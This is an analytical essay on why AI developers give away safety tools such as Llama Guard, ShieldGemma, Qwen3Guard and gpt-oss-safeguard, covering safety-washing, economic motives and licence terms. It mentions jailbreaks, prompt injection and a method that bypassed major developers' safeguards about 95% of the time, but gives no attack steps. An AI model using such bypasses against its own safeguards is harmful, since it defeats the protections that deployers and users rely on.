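# Free AI safety tools: public good, marketing or safety-washing?

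## What safety tools do AI companies give away, and what are they accused of?

Several large AI developers, including Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba, OpenAI and Nvidia, have published free software that other organisations can use to make AI products safer. The most common type is a guard model, which labels prompts, replies or posts as allowed or not under a set of rules. Developers also give away safety tests, written policies and security software. A "safety tool release" is a developer's free publication of any of these tools for others to use.

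Critics say AI developers release these tools to advertise their own models and to have an argument against regulation, while defenders say the tools help companies that could never have built such protection themselves.

### How a guard model works

Suppose a small shop puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about orders. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose language model, which will sometimes discuss topics the shop wants to avoid, so the shop adds a guard model. The guard model checks each customer message, and each chatbot reply before the customer sees it, and labels it "safe" or "unsafe", adding a category if it is unsafe. It labels a question about a late parcel safe, and the message passes through. It labels a message asking how to make a bomb unsafe, category "violent", and the website shows a stock refusal. The guard model only supplies the label, and the shop's own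 software controls what happens next.

Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3Guard*, which introduces the company's guard model, gives a nearly identical example. The model labels the bomb question unsafe and violent. Given the same question with a chatbot's polite refusal, it labels the reply safe and marks it as a refusal. The question and reply are checked separately because either can be harmful when the other isn't. Qwen3Guard also has a middle label, "controversial", which a company can count as safe or unsafe depending on how strict it wants to be.

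The developer sets the categories in most guard models. NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* (2025), a reference page for a Meta guard model, lists among others self-harm, erotica, false information about voting, and attempts to abuse a model's ability to run code. The shop may have different worries. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, gives the example of a customer service chatbot that turns rude or reveals internal refund rules. To catch such replies, the shop would once have had to collect many examples of violations, train its own classifier (a model that sorts items into categories), and repeat this whenever its rules changed. Some newer guard models avoid this by reading a policy that the shop writes in ordinary language. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls the older kind of guard model "prebaked".

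The shop is a smaller deployer, meaning an organisation that runs AI in a product or moderates a platform but lacks the staff or data to build its own safeguards. It can get a guard model in two ways.

One way to use a guard model is to download one with open weights, meaning that the developer has published its numerical parameters so that anyone can run or modify it. The shop then runs the model on machines it owns or rents. It pays for the computing, but it need not send customers' messages to the developer, and the developer cannot take the model back. The other way is to send each message to a company's servers and receive a label in return, as with OpenAI's Moderation API and some of Google's classifiers. The company provides the computing and can change or close the service when it likes.

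Many developers give away safety tools and also offer them as services. Alibaba publishes Qwen3Guard for download and runs a cloud service based on the same technology. NVIDIA offers its NeMo Guardrails software both as open-source code and as a ready-packaged service.

### The main releases

Meta started its series of free safety tools on 7 December 2023 with Purple Llama, named after the security practice of combining attackers (the red team) with defenders (the blue team). The project contained Llama Guard, a guard model, and CyberSec Eval, a set of tests of whether a language model suggests insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) said the project aimed to "level the playing field" for developers, and also spoke of "standardizing" how the industry builds and uses such tools. It mentioned more than 100 million downloads of Meta's Llama models and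 said the tests would help address risks named in the White House commitments on responsible AI.

Google followed on 31 July 2024 with ShieldGemma, a family of guard models covering hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) announced it in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* alongside a new small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and wrote that deploying open models responsibly "requires significant effort from developers and researchers". According to Google's *ShieldGemma* page, a later version checks images.

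IBM released Granite Guardian on 21 October 2024, as part of the third generation of its Granite models. It can check the inputs and outputs of any language model, including a competitor's. Soule and Bergmann (2024) were unusually frank about the commercial side, writing in *IBM Granite 3.0* that IBM believes "responsible AI is a competitive advantage".

On 29 April 2025, Meta released Llama Guard 4, which handles images as well as text, LlamaFirewall, which coordinates several guard models, and updated versions of its other tools. Meta ended its announcement, *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025), by saying it hoped the updates would "make it even easier for developers to build with Llama". It released the tools at LlamaCon, its event for developers, where it also launched a service for running Llama models on its servers (*Everything we announced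 at our first-ever LlamaCon*, 2025).

Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in autumn 2025, in three sizes and with support for 119 languages and dialects. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents it as fixing two faults in earlier guard models. Those models usually offered only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", which don't suit companies that differ in what they tolerate, and they couldn't check a reply until it was complete. One version of Qwen3Guard checks a reply piece by piece as the chatbot produces it.

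On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that reads the user's own policy, in two sizes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. OpenAI prepared the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that develops and shares open safety software and is funded by technology companies and foundations. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* puts ROOST's funding at $27 million.

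Nvidia, which makes most of its money from the chips that AI runs on, has the most varied collection of free safety tools. NeMo Guardrails lets a company set limits on a chatbot, such as not talking about politics, according to AI Alliance's *The state of open source trust*. Garak is a scanner that security teams can run on a model before release to look for data leaks and ways around its restrictions. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists it with several other free tools. Nvidia also offers guard models, including one that NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* (2026) dates to 16 March 2026 and a successor that followed on 4 June. Nvidia made the successor by further training Google's open-weight Gemma 3, according to OpenRouter's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026).

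Google, IBM and, in 2025, Meta announced their guard models together with a new model or service of their own. This timing is weak evidence of marketing, because a company worried about misuse of its new open model would also want to publish the guard model on the same day.

### The promotion reading and the public-good reading

On the promotion reading, safety tool releases mainly serve the developer's market position and its case against regulation. The harshest statement of this view is Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*, which appeared shortly after Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama models to develop AI tools. The article argues that once Meta has published a model's weights, it cannot stop anyone from misusing the model, because it has no account to close and cannot push out a fix. The "safety layer" that Meta advertises is an optional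 download, yet Meta's executives cite such measures in congressional testimony and to the press. Transformer concludes that the safeguards are theatre and provide "political cover rather than meaningful protection".

This argument does not depend on guessing at anyone's motives. A guard model restrains a deployer's customers but not the deployer, who can leave it out. That is a serious objection if Meta offers Llama Guard as an answer to misuse by hostile states or criminals. It does not count against the shop's use of the model, since the shop installed it on purpose.

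Nolan reports a more commercial suspicion, from people she does not name, that OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard partly to reduce an advantage held by its rival Anthropic. Business customers liked Anthropic's Claude models partly for their reputation for stronger safety controls, and Menlo Ventures estimated in July 2025 that Anthropic had 32% of the business market for language models and OpenAI had 25%. A free tool that let any company build similar controls would narrow that gap. A year earlier, TechCrunch made a milder remark about Google, describing the Gemma models as an effort "to foster goodwill within the developer community" in an extract reproduced in APH Networks' *Google releases new ‘open’ AI models with a focus on safety*.

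John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, has a related worry that doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. In a comment that Nolan quotes, he argues that if the whole industry adopts one company's safety standards, it risks "institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety". A guard model that applies the deployer's own policy partly addresses this concern, though OpenAI's training still shapes how the model interprets the policy.

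Those who see the releases as a public good say they give others, especially smaller deployers, protection they would otherwise lack. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. Open weights fit this definition well, since one deployer's copy of a guard model takes nothing from anyone else's and anyone can download it. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls gpt-oss-safeguard a "permanent shared resource" that can "never be withdrawn or rolled back". The developers naturally see their own work this way. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says in the same announcement that safety tools "should be available for all to study, modify and reuse".

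OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard and ROOST worked on the release, so independent opinions count for more. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Nolan that the model is probably useful to small enterprises that could not train one like it themselves. David Krueger, a professor at the Mila research institute, had complained that published weights also help attackers. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative defended the release, saying that determined attackers will get through anyway. Trager's own group had stumbled on a method that bypassed the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. Open tools are still worth having against less determined attackers.

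The strongest version of the public-good reading does not depend on companies being generous. OpenAI may well want Anthropic's customers, but the shop now has a guard model, and without the free one it would probably have had none.

### Three separate claims

The accusation against the developers contains three claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

**The release promotes the developer's models.** This is true if a free tool leads people to choose the developer's models or makes it harder to leave them. Meta's wish to make it easier "to build with Llama" is some evidence for the claim. IBM made Granite Guardian work with any language model, which is some evidence against it, at least on the technical side. Even if the claim is true, the promotion may not have harmed anyone, because a tool can attract customers by being good.

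**Companies are accused of using the releases to resist regulation.** Evidence for this has to come from what companies tell lawmakers. In July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* asks policymakers to treat open models and security tooling "as defensive assets, not liabilities". The launch came one working day after Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a letter backing open weights. Google and OpenAI joined them over the weekend and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). But a company can support open weights without claiming that free guard models make regulation unnecessary.

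**Companies are accused of presenting a release as more safety than it delivers.** Such complaints began almost at once. Willison, in *Announcing Purple Llama*, was disappointed that Meta's material mentioned prompt injection (an attack that plants text to make a model disregard its instructions) only once, and described it incorrectly. Some of the experts in Nolan's article fear that gpt-oss-safeguard will give companies a false sense of security. The charge is somewhat weaker against OpenAI because it published the model's limits at release, including that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

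### Where the word "safety-washing" comes from

Safety-washing means presenting an activity as a larger contribution to safety than it is, to gain reputation or avoid scrutiny. Scholl (2022) proposed the word, by analogy with greenwashing, in *Safetywashing*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss risks from advanced AI. The post opened with the example of an oil company that spent little on a butterfly preserve and many millions advertising it. Scholl expected that as AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, attracted more money and attention, more people would exaggerate how much their projects helped. One reader replied that the term had already been common among people working on AI ethics in 2018.

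Scholl also conceded that greenwashing often does some good. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels save the hotel money and probably help the environment slightly. A free guard model could likewise benefit the company that releases it and still do some good.

A second forum post, *Beware safety washing*, drew an objection to the term that has recurred since. The objection is that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to show that a company is doing it wrong. This is a strong objection for alignment research but a weaker one for a guard model, because anyone can feed the model harmful messages and count how many it catches.

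Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether popular safety benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score) measure safety or just a model's general capability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on a dozen capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the single direction along which the models differed most. This direction accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position along it became its capabilities score. Finally, for each safety benchmark, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their safety scores. A correlation of 100% means that the two scores put the models in exactly the same order, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

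| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not flattering the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
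| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams built to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. By that standard, TruthfulQA was close to being another capability test. Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, see its "safety" scores rise, and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues name public relations as one cause of such misrepresentation, especially when a company is under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. That is their interpretation, since the correlations show that companies could misrepresent progress this way but not how often they do.

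The meaning of "safety-washing" has kept changing. *Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper, uses the term to mean that current evaluations systematically overestimate language models' safety, whether or not anyone intended this.

Critics of safety tool releases suspect that a real safety tool does less than its publisher suggests, or that the publisher releases it mainly for reasons other than safety. Ren and colleagues studied a different charge, that capability gains are relabelled as safety gains. A guard model is a separate component, and adding one does not make the shop's chatbot more capable. A correlation with capability scores therefore could not settle either suspicion. That would take evidence about what the tool catches, who uses it, and what the company tells customers and lawmakers about it.

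## Why would a company give a safety tool away?

A company that gives away a guard model still has to pay the people who build it. When large technology companies started paying programmers to write free software, economists began to study the practice and found several ways it can be profitable.

### Selling something else

The most common explanation is that the free product helps sell another one. Two products are complements if each is more valuable when used with the other, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. *Strategy Letter V*, a 2002 essay by the software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky, argued that smart companies therefore try to make their products' complements as cheap as possible. Programmers now call this "commoditizing your complement". One of Spolsky's examples was IBM, which was spending heavily on free software while turning itself into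 a consulting business. Companies that pay less for software have more money left to spend on consultants.

A guard model is a complement to a language model. A shop that is nervous about putting a chatbot in front of customers will be more willing to pay for one if it can screen the replies. The guard model's maker gains only if the shop then buys from that company. A tool that works with every language model may help competitors, unless its maker sells something they all need, as Nvidia does with chips.

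Open-weight language models need separate safety tools more than closed ones do. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can screen messages there, but once it publishes the weights, the screening is up to whoever runs the model. Meta's documentation for Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model from October 2026, recommends deploying it with "additional guardrails suited to the specific use case" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). A developer that publishes such models therefore has a commercial reason to make guardrails easy to get.

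In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole explain that giving a product away makes sense only if the extra profit on a complementary product exceeds what the company could have earned by selling the first one. Companies that are too small or too far behind to compete in a market are therefore the most tempted to give their product away. A company probably gives up little by releasing a free guard model, since OpenAI's moderation service is free and a competitor could not charge much for something similar. It would give up much more by releasing a leading language model for free.

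### Standards, reputation and recruits

A company may also want others to build on its technology because some products are worth more to each user when more people use them. An early lead can therefore grow even if a competitor's product is better. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed this effect in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985).

The part of a guard model most likely to become a standard is its list of categories of harmful content. If many companies sort content into one developer's categories, other people will build their test sets and software around them, and that developer's next model will fit in without any changes. Meta has only limited control of this kind, because later versions of Llama Guard use categories based on a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium.

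Lerner and Tirole also asked why programmers would work on free software without pay. Part of their answer was that outsiders can see who wrote good code, which brings those programmers esteem and job offers. Employers can benefit from this desire for recognition too. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual biologists received and found that employers who let them take part in open science tended to offer lower salaries. A company that lets its safety researchers publish their tools may also find it cheaper to hire and keep them. That is an inference from biology, though, and nobody seems to have measured this effect for safety tools.

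### Keeping regulation away

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett showed how a company can gain by restraining itself before a government forces it to. They modelled pollution as a game. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which is costly even if they win. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard.

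Consumers will campaign for a law only if they expect its benefits to exceed the cost of the campaign. A company can therefore cut pollution just enough that the further improvement from a law wouldn't justify campaigning for it. The company ends up with a weaker standard than the law might have imposed, and consumers get cleaner air without paying for a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues found conditions under which both sides are better off. They also found that companies cut their toxic releases more where conservation groups had gained members, which they took as a sign that regulation was more likely.

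A free guard model could work in the same way, if lawmakers see it as a reason to leave AI companies alone. But the economic model rests on the assumption that the voluntary step reduces the harm, and consumers may be wrong about that. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, also from 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that the American chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster. Its members did not improve their environmental performance faster than other companies, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

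Some laws reward openness directly. The EU's AI Act exempts free and open models from some of the documentation developers owe regulators, unless they pose systemic risk, according to *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026).

### Concern for safety

People who build safety tools may want AI to be safer. In *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole distinguished three kinds of corporate good works: those that raise long-run profit, those that customers, investors or staff want enough to pay for, and those that managers pursue with shareholders' money because they themselves care. A guard model could be any of these. An engineer may propose it because they worry about suicidal teenagers, and a vice-president may approve it because it will look good at a developer conference.

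Self-interest and concern for safety also overlap. If a small company's chatbot gives a child dangerous advice, newspapers may blame the developer of the underlying model, and lawmakers may blame the whole industry. A large developer has more to lose from this than a small one, so it can have a selfish reason to make other companies' products safer.

### Why one company may pay for everyone

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why groups often fail to get something that all their members want. If everyone will enjoy a public good whether or not they helped pay for it, each member has a reason to let the others pay. But Olson argued that if one member is so large, or wants the good so much, that its own share of the benefit covers the entire cost, it will pay for the good alone. Everyone else then gets it free.

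Let C be the cost of the good, V its total value to the group, and F the fraction of that value that goes to the largest member. That member gains by paying the whole cost if F × V is greater than C, or equivalently if F is greater than C/V. If the good is worth much more than it costs, even a small fraction of the value is enough to make paying worthwhile.

In this invented example, a guard model costs its maker $2 million a year to build and update. It brings the maker $3 million a year in extra sales of a language model and saves 1,000 smaller deployers $20,000 each. The table compares this with a second case in which the maker gains only $1 million, perhaps because its customers have moved to a competitor.

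| Invented figures, per year | Maker gains $3 million | Maker gains $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Savings for 1,000 smaller deployers | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total value (V) | $23 million | $21 million |
| Cost to the maker (C) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Maker's share of the value (F) | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Share needed to cover the cost (C/V) | 8.7% | 9.5% |
| Maker's profit or loss | $1 million profit | $1 million loss |
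| Does a profit-seeking maker supply the tool? | Yes | No |

In the first case, the maker releases the tool purely for profit, and 87% of the value still goes to the smaller deployers. In the second, the tool would save those deployers just as much, but the maker will not release it, or stops paying for upkeep if it already has. The total loss is $19 million a year, which is the $21 million of value minus the $2 million the maker no longer spends. With open weights, the loss would come gradually, because existing copies keep running but people find new ways to bypass them and nobody fixes the gaps.

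The smaller deployers could rescue the tool by paying $1,000 each. That would cover the maker's loss and leave each of them with $19,000 of its savings. But any one of them could leave the other 999 to pay and still download the model. Olson thought that large groups usually need compulsion, such as taxes, or private rewards for contributors. The nonprofit ROOST avoids the problem by relying on a few large funders.

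Olson also expected the large member to supply too little even when it did pay. Suppose that adding support for more languages would cost the maker $500,000, bring it $100,000, and save each of the 1,000 deployers $2,000. The improvement is worth $2.1 million in total, over four times what it costs, but a profit-seeking maker will still leave it out. A company can therefore profit from releasing a tool that lacks the features smaller deployers most need.

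The sums involved are tiny for the largest developers. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta's revenue was $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $2 million about every four minutes. A vague hope of goodwill could be enough to justify a guard model at such a company, but the company would also hardly notice if someone cancelled it.

### What Meta has said about its reasons

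Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has explained the business case for openness, though he was mostly talking about language models. On an earnings call in April 2023, he told analysts that Meta, unlike some competitors, did not sell cloud computing, so it would benefit if the industry standardised on Meta's tools and other people improved them. On another call, in February 2024, he said that outside scrutiny makes open software safer and more efficient, that being the standard makes it easier to bring other people's innovations into Meta's products, and that openness helps to recruit researchers. He added that Meta would give up little because its data and products were unique.

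Zuckerberg's July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, made the same case to the public. Its main economic claim was that Meta's business was not selling access to AI models, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue. Zuckerberg also complained about the limits Apple had placed on Meta's apps, and wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's AI in the same way. He predicted that Llama combined with safety systems like Llama Guard would probably be safer than closed models.

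These statements support the promotion reading, but executives have a reason to make free releases sound profitable to investors and generous to the public. The claim about revenue is more useful than either kind of message because readers can check it against what Meta did when its business changed.

### Meta's policy now

The change began in July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) linked this shift to the risks of superintelligence. On an earnings call that week, Zuckerberg also wondered whether sharing very large models would mainly help competitors.

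In April 2026, Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, without its weights. It offered selected partners a private preview through an API (a service that lets other companies' software use the model). Fortune (2026) called this arrangement "even more proprietary" than the paid models of Meta's rivals. The Decoder connected the move to Meta's enormous spending on AI, which would eventually have to start paying for itself. The decision worried developers who had built projects on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*.

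Meta now sells access to its AI models, something Zuckerberg's 2024 essay said was not its business. Its developer site offers images from one model at one cent each, and Meta priced a later version of Muse Spark below most comparable models. Zuckerberg presented the low pricing as an attack on other laboratories' high margins, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidise its AI with advertising revenue.

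In August 2026, Meta published Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which argued that spreading AI widely keeps any one company or government from becoming too powerful, and promised that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under a licence that Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, described as "permissive". Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) read the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, highlighted Zuckerberg's complaint that American restrictions benefit foreign laboratories.

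On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder, its first model near the frontier, and did not release the weights. Three days later it published the weights of the less capable Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, stated the present policy as "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", and gave both safety and capabilities as reasons. Constantin notes that Zuckerberg had said nearly the opposite five weeks earlier, when he called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The two statements conflict less if he meant laboratories that keep a model for their own use, rather than companies that sell access to a closed one.

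Muse Spark Open also comes with conditions. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". Lambert reads the licence as requiring products that use the model to display "Built with Muse", and companies with revenue above $20 million a month to get a separate agreement with Meta. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

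This history fits Lerner and Tirole's account well. Meta gave its best models away while it sold no access to them, and stopped when it began selling access. It now gives away a model that trails the best Chinese open-weight models, and charges for one that competes with the leading models. Safety could also explain part of this pattern, since more capable models are more dangerous if misused, and Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release. But safety does not explain why Meta charges companies with high revenue a fee.

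Meta's reasons for closing its best language model don't apply directly to guard models, because Meta does not depend on selling them and they are hardly dangerous to publish. Guard models could still lose their purpose if fewer people ran Meta's open models. Meta's developer page *Muse Spark 1.3* still lists the safety tools as "Llama Protections", next to the new Muse models.

### Does openness entrench large companies?

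David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make a broader criticism in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They accept that open releases let people inspect, reuse and adapt AI systems, but argue that this does little to spread power because a few large companies still control the computing, the data and the routes to customers. They say openness can even strengthen those companies. Their main examples are Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, which are free software for building AI. Outside developers learn the company's way of working and improve its tools without pay, and the company can easily adopt the improvements and later hire the developers. Widder and colleagues also argue that companies use the language of openness to seek lighter regulation.

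Muse Spark Open's weights are free for many users, but running the 816-billion-parameter model at home takes two high-end Apple computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Most companies will rent the computing instead, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among those that offer the weights.

Defenders of open weights reply that the alternative is worse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, lists among the benefits of open models that more people get to decide what behaviour is acceptable and that the market may become less concentrated. Some evidence supports this. Nvidia built one of its guard models on Google's Gemma, which it could not have done if Gemma were closed. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that would have outranked the best Western ones if not for that October's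 releases, so openness has not limited competition to large American companies, although some of the Chinese developers are also very large.

The reply is stronger for guard models than for language models. Many guard models are small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the shop can run one without a large company's data centre. If the developer had kept the guard model to itself, the shop would have been worse off and the developer probably just as powerful.

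But the critics have identified a real danger. A free guard model from a large developer makes it harder for an independent company to sell a similar one. If the independent companies give up, the shop will have no other supplier when the developer loses interest.

### When the benefit is likely to end

A developer's selfish motives are therefore weak evidence that its free tool isn't a public good. They are more useful for predicting how long others will benefit, because each kind of gain to the developer ends at a different time.

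A developer that uses a guard model to support its open language models has a reason to maintain it for as long as people use those models, and much less reason afterwards. If the developer hopes to set a standard, its interest may fade once that standard has clearly succeeded or failed. If it wants to discourage regulation, Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts that it will put in less effort when a law becomes less likely. A company seeking a better reputation gains more from launching a tool than from maintaining it, since journalists rarely report that a company has fixed a bug in an old guard model. Real concern for safety could keep a company maintaining its tool after all of these benefits have ended, though budget cuts could still stop the work.

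Smaller deployers can partly protect themselves by choosing a guard model whose licence lets anyone modify and redistribute it. A nonprofit or another company can then take over the upkeep when the original developer stops. Somebody would still have to pay for that work, and Olson's argument suggests that each deployer who benefits will wait for someone else to do so.

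## Do the tools tie their users to the developer's own models?

A free guard model helps its developer sell other products if it is awkward to use with a competitor's chatbot or expensive to replace. The developer could create either obstacle through the tool's licence, the model and software it depends on, or its definition of harm, or by making it work only on the output of the developer's own models.

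### What the licences require

The shop must accept Meta's Llama 4 licence to download Llama Guard 4. The licence lets the shop use, change and share the model for free, but anyone who offers a product or service containing Llama material must "prominently display" the words "Built with Llama". According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, for example, a statement in the first few sentences of a page about the product is prominent enough, but one on the last page of a four-page article is not.

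The licence makes no exception for guard models. If a shop's chatbot runs on Claude, from Meta's competitor Anthropic, but uses Llama Guard to screen the replies, a literal reading of the licence would require the shop to advertise Meta by displaying "Built with Llama".

A second rule requires anyone who trains an AI model on Llama material or its output, and then distributes that model, to give it a name beginning with "Llama". A guard model's output is its labels, so a company that had Llama Guard label thousands of messages, trained a small classifier on them and published it would have to put Meta's brand in front of its own. One of Nvidia's guard models is called *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*. The rule replaced a stricter one in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences, which banned training other models on Llama's output altogether.

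Companies that had more than 700 million users in the month before Llama 4's release need separate permission from Meta to use the model. Fortune (2023) described the original version of this clause, in the Llama 2 licence, as a move "to lock out rivals". The clause does not affect the shop, and a start-up that passes 700 million users later keeps its rights.

Smaller deployers in Europe have a more serious problem. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to "any multimodal models included in Llama 4" from companies whose principal place of business is in the European Union. The policy does not name Llama Guard 4, but the exclusion appears to cover it because it handles images as well as text. According to Meta, companies based elsewhere may still sell products containing these models in the EU. If this reading is right, a shop in Chicago could use Llama Guard 4 to screen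 messages from customers in Lyon, but a shop in Lyon could not. Llama Guard 4 would then not be a public good for EU companies, though they could still use the older, text-only Llama Guard 3.

The same policy bans using Llama 4 in operating critical infrastructure. The ban makes some sense for a language model, but it also seems to stop an electricity company from using Llama Guard to screen commands from an AI system that helps run the grid.

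Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which apply to ShieldGemma, don't set a naming rule, require a slogan or limit the number of users. Anyone who passes the model on must bind the recipients to Google's list of prohibited uses, and Google may restrict any use it reasonably believes breaks the terms. Both Google and Meta can end the licence of a user who breaks it, and that user must then delete the model. Neither company can easily delete the model from the shop's computer itself, but once the licence ends, the shop can't lawfully keep using it.

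OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use, changes and redistribution. Users have to do little more than keep the legal notices and mark what they changed. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) states that a separate usage policy also applies.

Nvidia releases Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety under an open licence called OpenMDW, but also lists Google's Gemma terms because it built the model on Gemma. A deployer who chose Nvidia's tool to avoid Google's conditions would still be subject to them.

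### The "open washing" complaint

Meta has been accused of "open washing" over its licence, which means presenting a product as open source when its terms are not. The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists* covers the dispute in 2024. That year the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, drafted a definition for AI. The draft required enough information about training data, code and weights for others to replicate a model. Llama did not meet the draft definition because Meta withheld the training data and restricted use. Mark Surman, head of the Mozilla Foundation, said a clear definition would free developers from being "at the whim" of Mark Zuckerberg's goodwill.

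A year later, Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, objected to the commercial restriction in particular. In ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*, she said people rely on open source "being usable by anyone for any purpose".

Meta replied that large language models are too costly and complex for a yes-or-no definition, that openness is a spectrum, and that no leading model met the initiative's standard. Meta's FAQ now avoids the term "open source" and calls the Llama licence "a bespoke commercial license".

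That defence is weaker for guard models. OpenAI released a guard model almost ten times the size of Llama Guard 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, so cost and complexity don't explain why Meta requires a slogan or sets a user limit. But the complaint about training data also applies to OpenAI. It published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard without the training examples, so the shop cannot look up which cases OpenAI used to train the model to recognise harassment.

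### The base model and the software

Developers usually make a guard model by retraining a language model they already have. Meta built Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, which processes text with one shared "expert" (a part of the network) and others that it selects from a set of sixteen. Meta deleted the sixteen, kept the shared one and trained the remaining network to label content. Users don't need any other Llama model to run Llama Guard 4.

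A guard model still inherits the licence and weaknesses of its base model. Meta warns that gaps in Llama 4's training data may limit Llama Guard's performance, for example in some languages. But a developer can switch to a different base model. Nvidia built its earlier text-only guard model on Meta's Llama and its successor on Google's Gemma, with the same list of harm categories.

The software ties users only weakly to the developer's own models. All four guard models run on Transformers, a free software library from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the model works correctly only with "harmony", OpenAI's own format for laying out messages, but common free programs for running models apply that format automatically. Nvidia's sample code uses OpenAI's software library to send messages to a copy of Nvidia's guard model on the user's own machine, so OpenAI never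 sees them.

Nvidia says it optimises its models for its own chips. OpenAI advertises that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model fits on one H100, which is also an Nvidia chip, so Nvidia can sell chips to users of either company's models.

### Do they work with competitors' chatbots?

A guard model takes the text of a conversation as input, so it can check replies from any company's chatbot. IBM designed Granite Guardian to do this. Google says ShieldGemma covers harms "across different models", although the *ShieldGemma model card* also places it in the "Gemma ecosystem".

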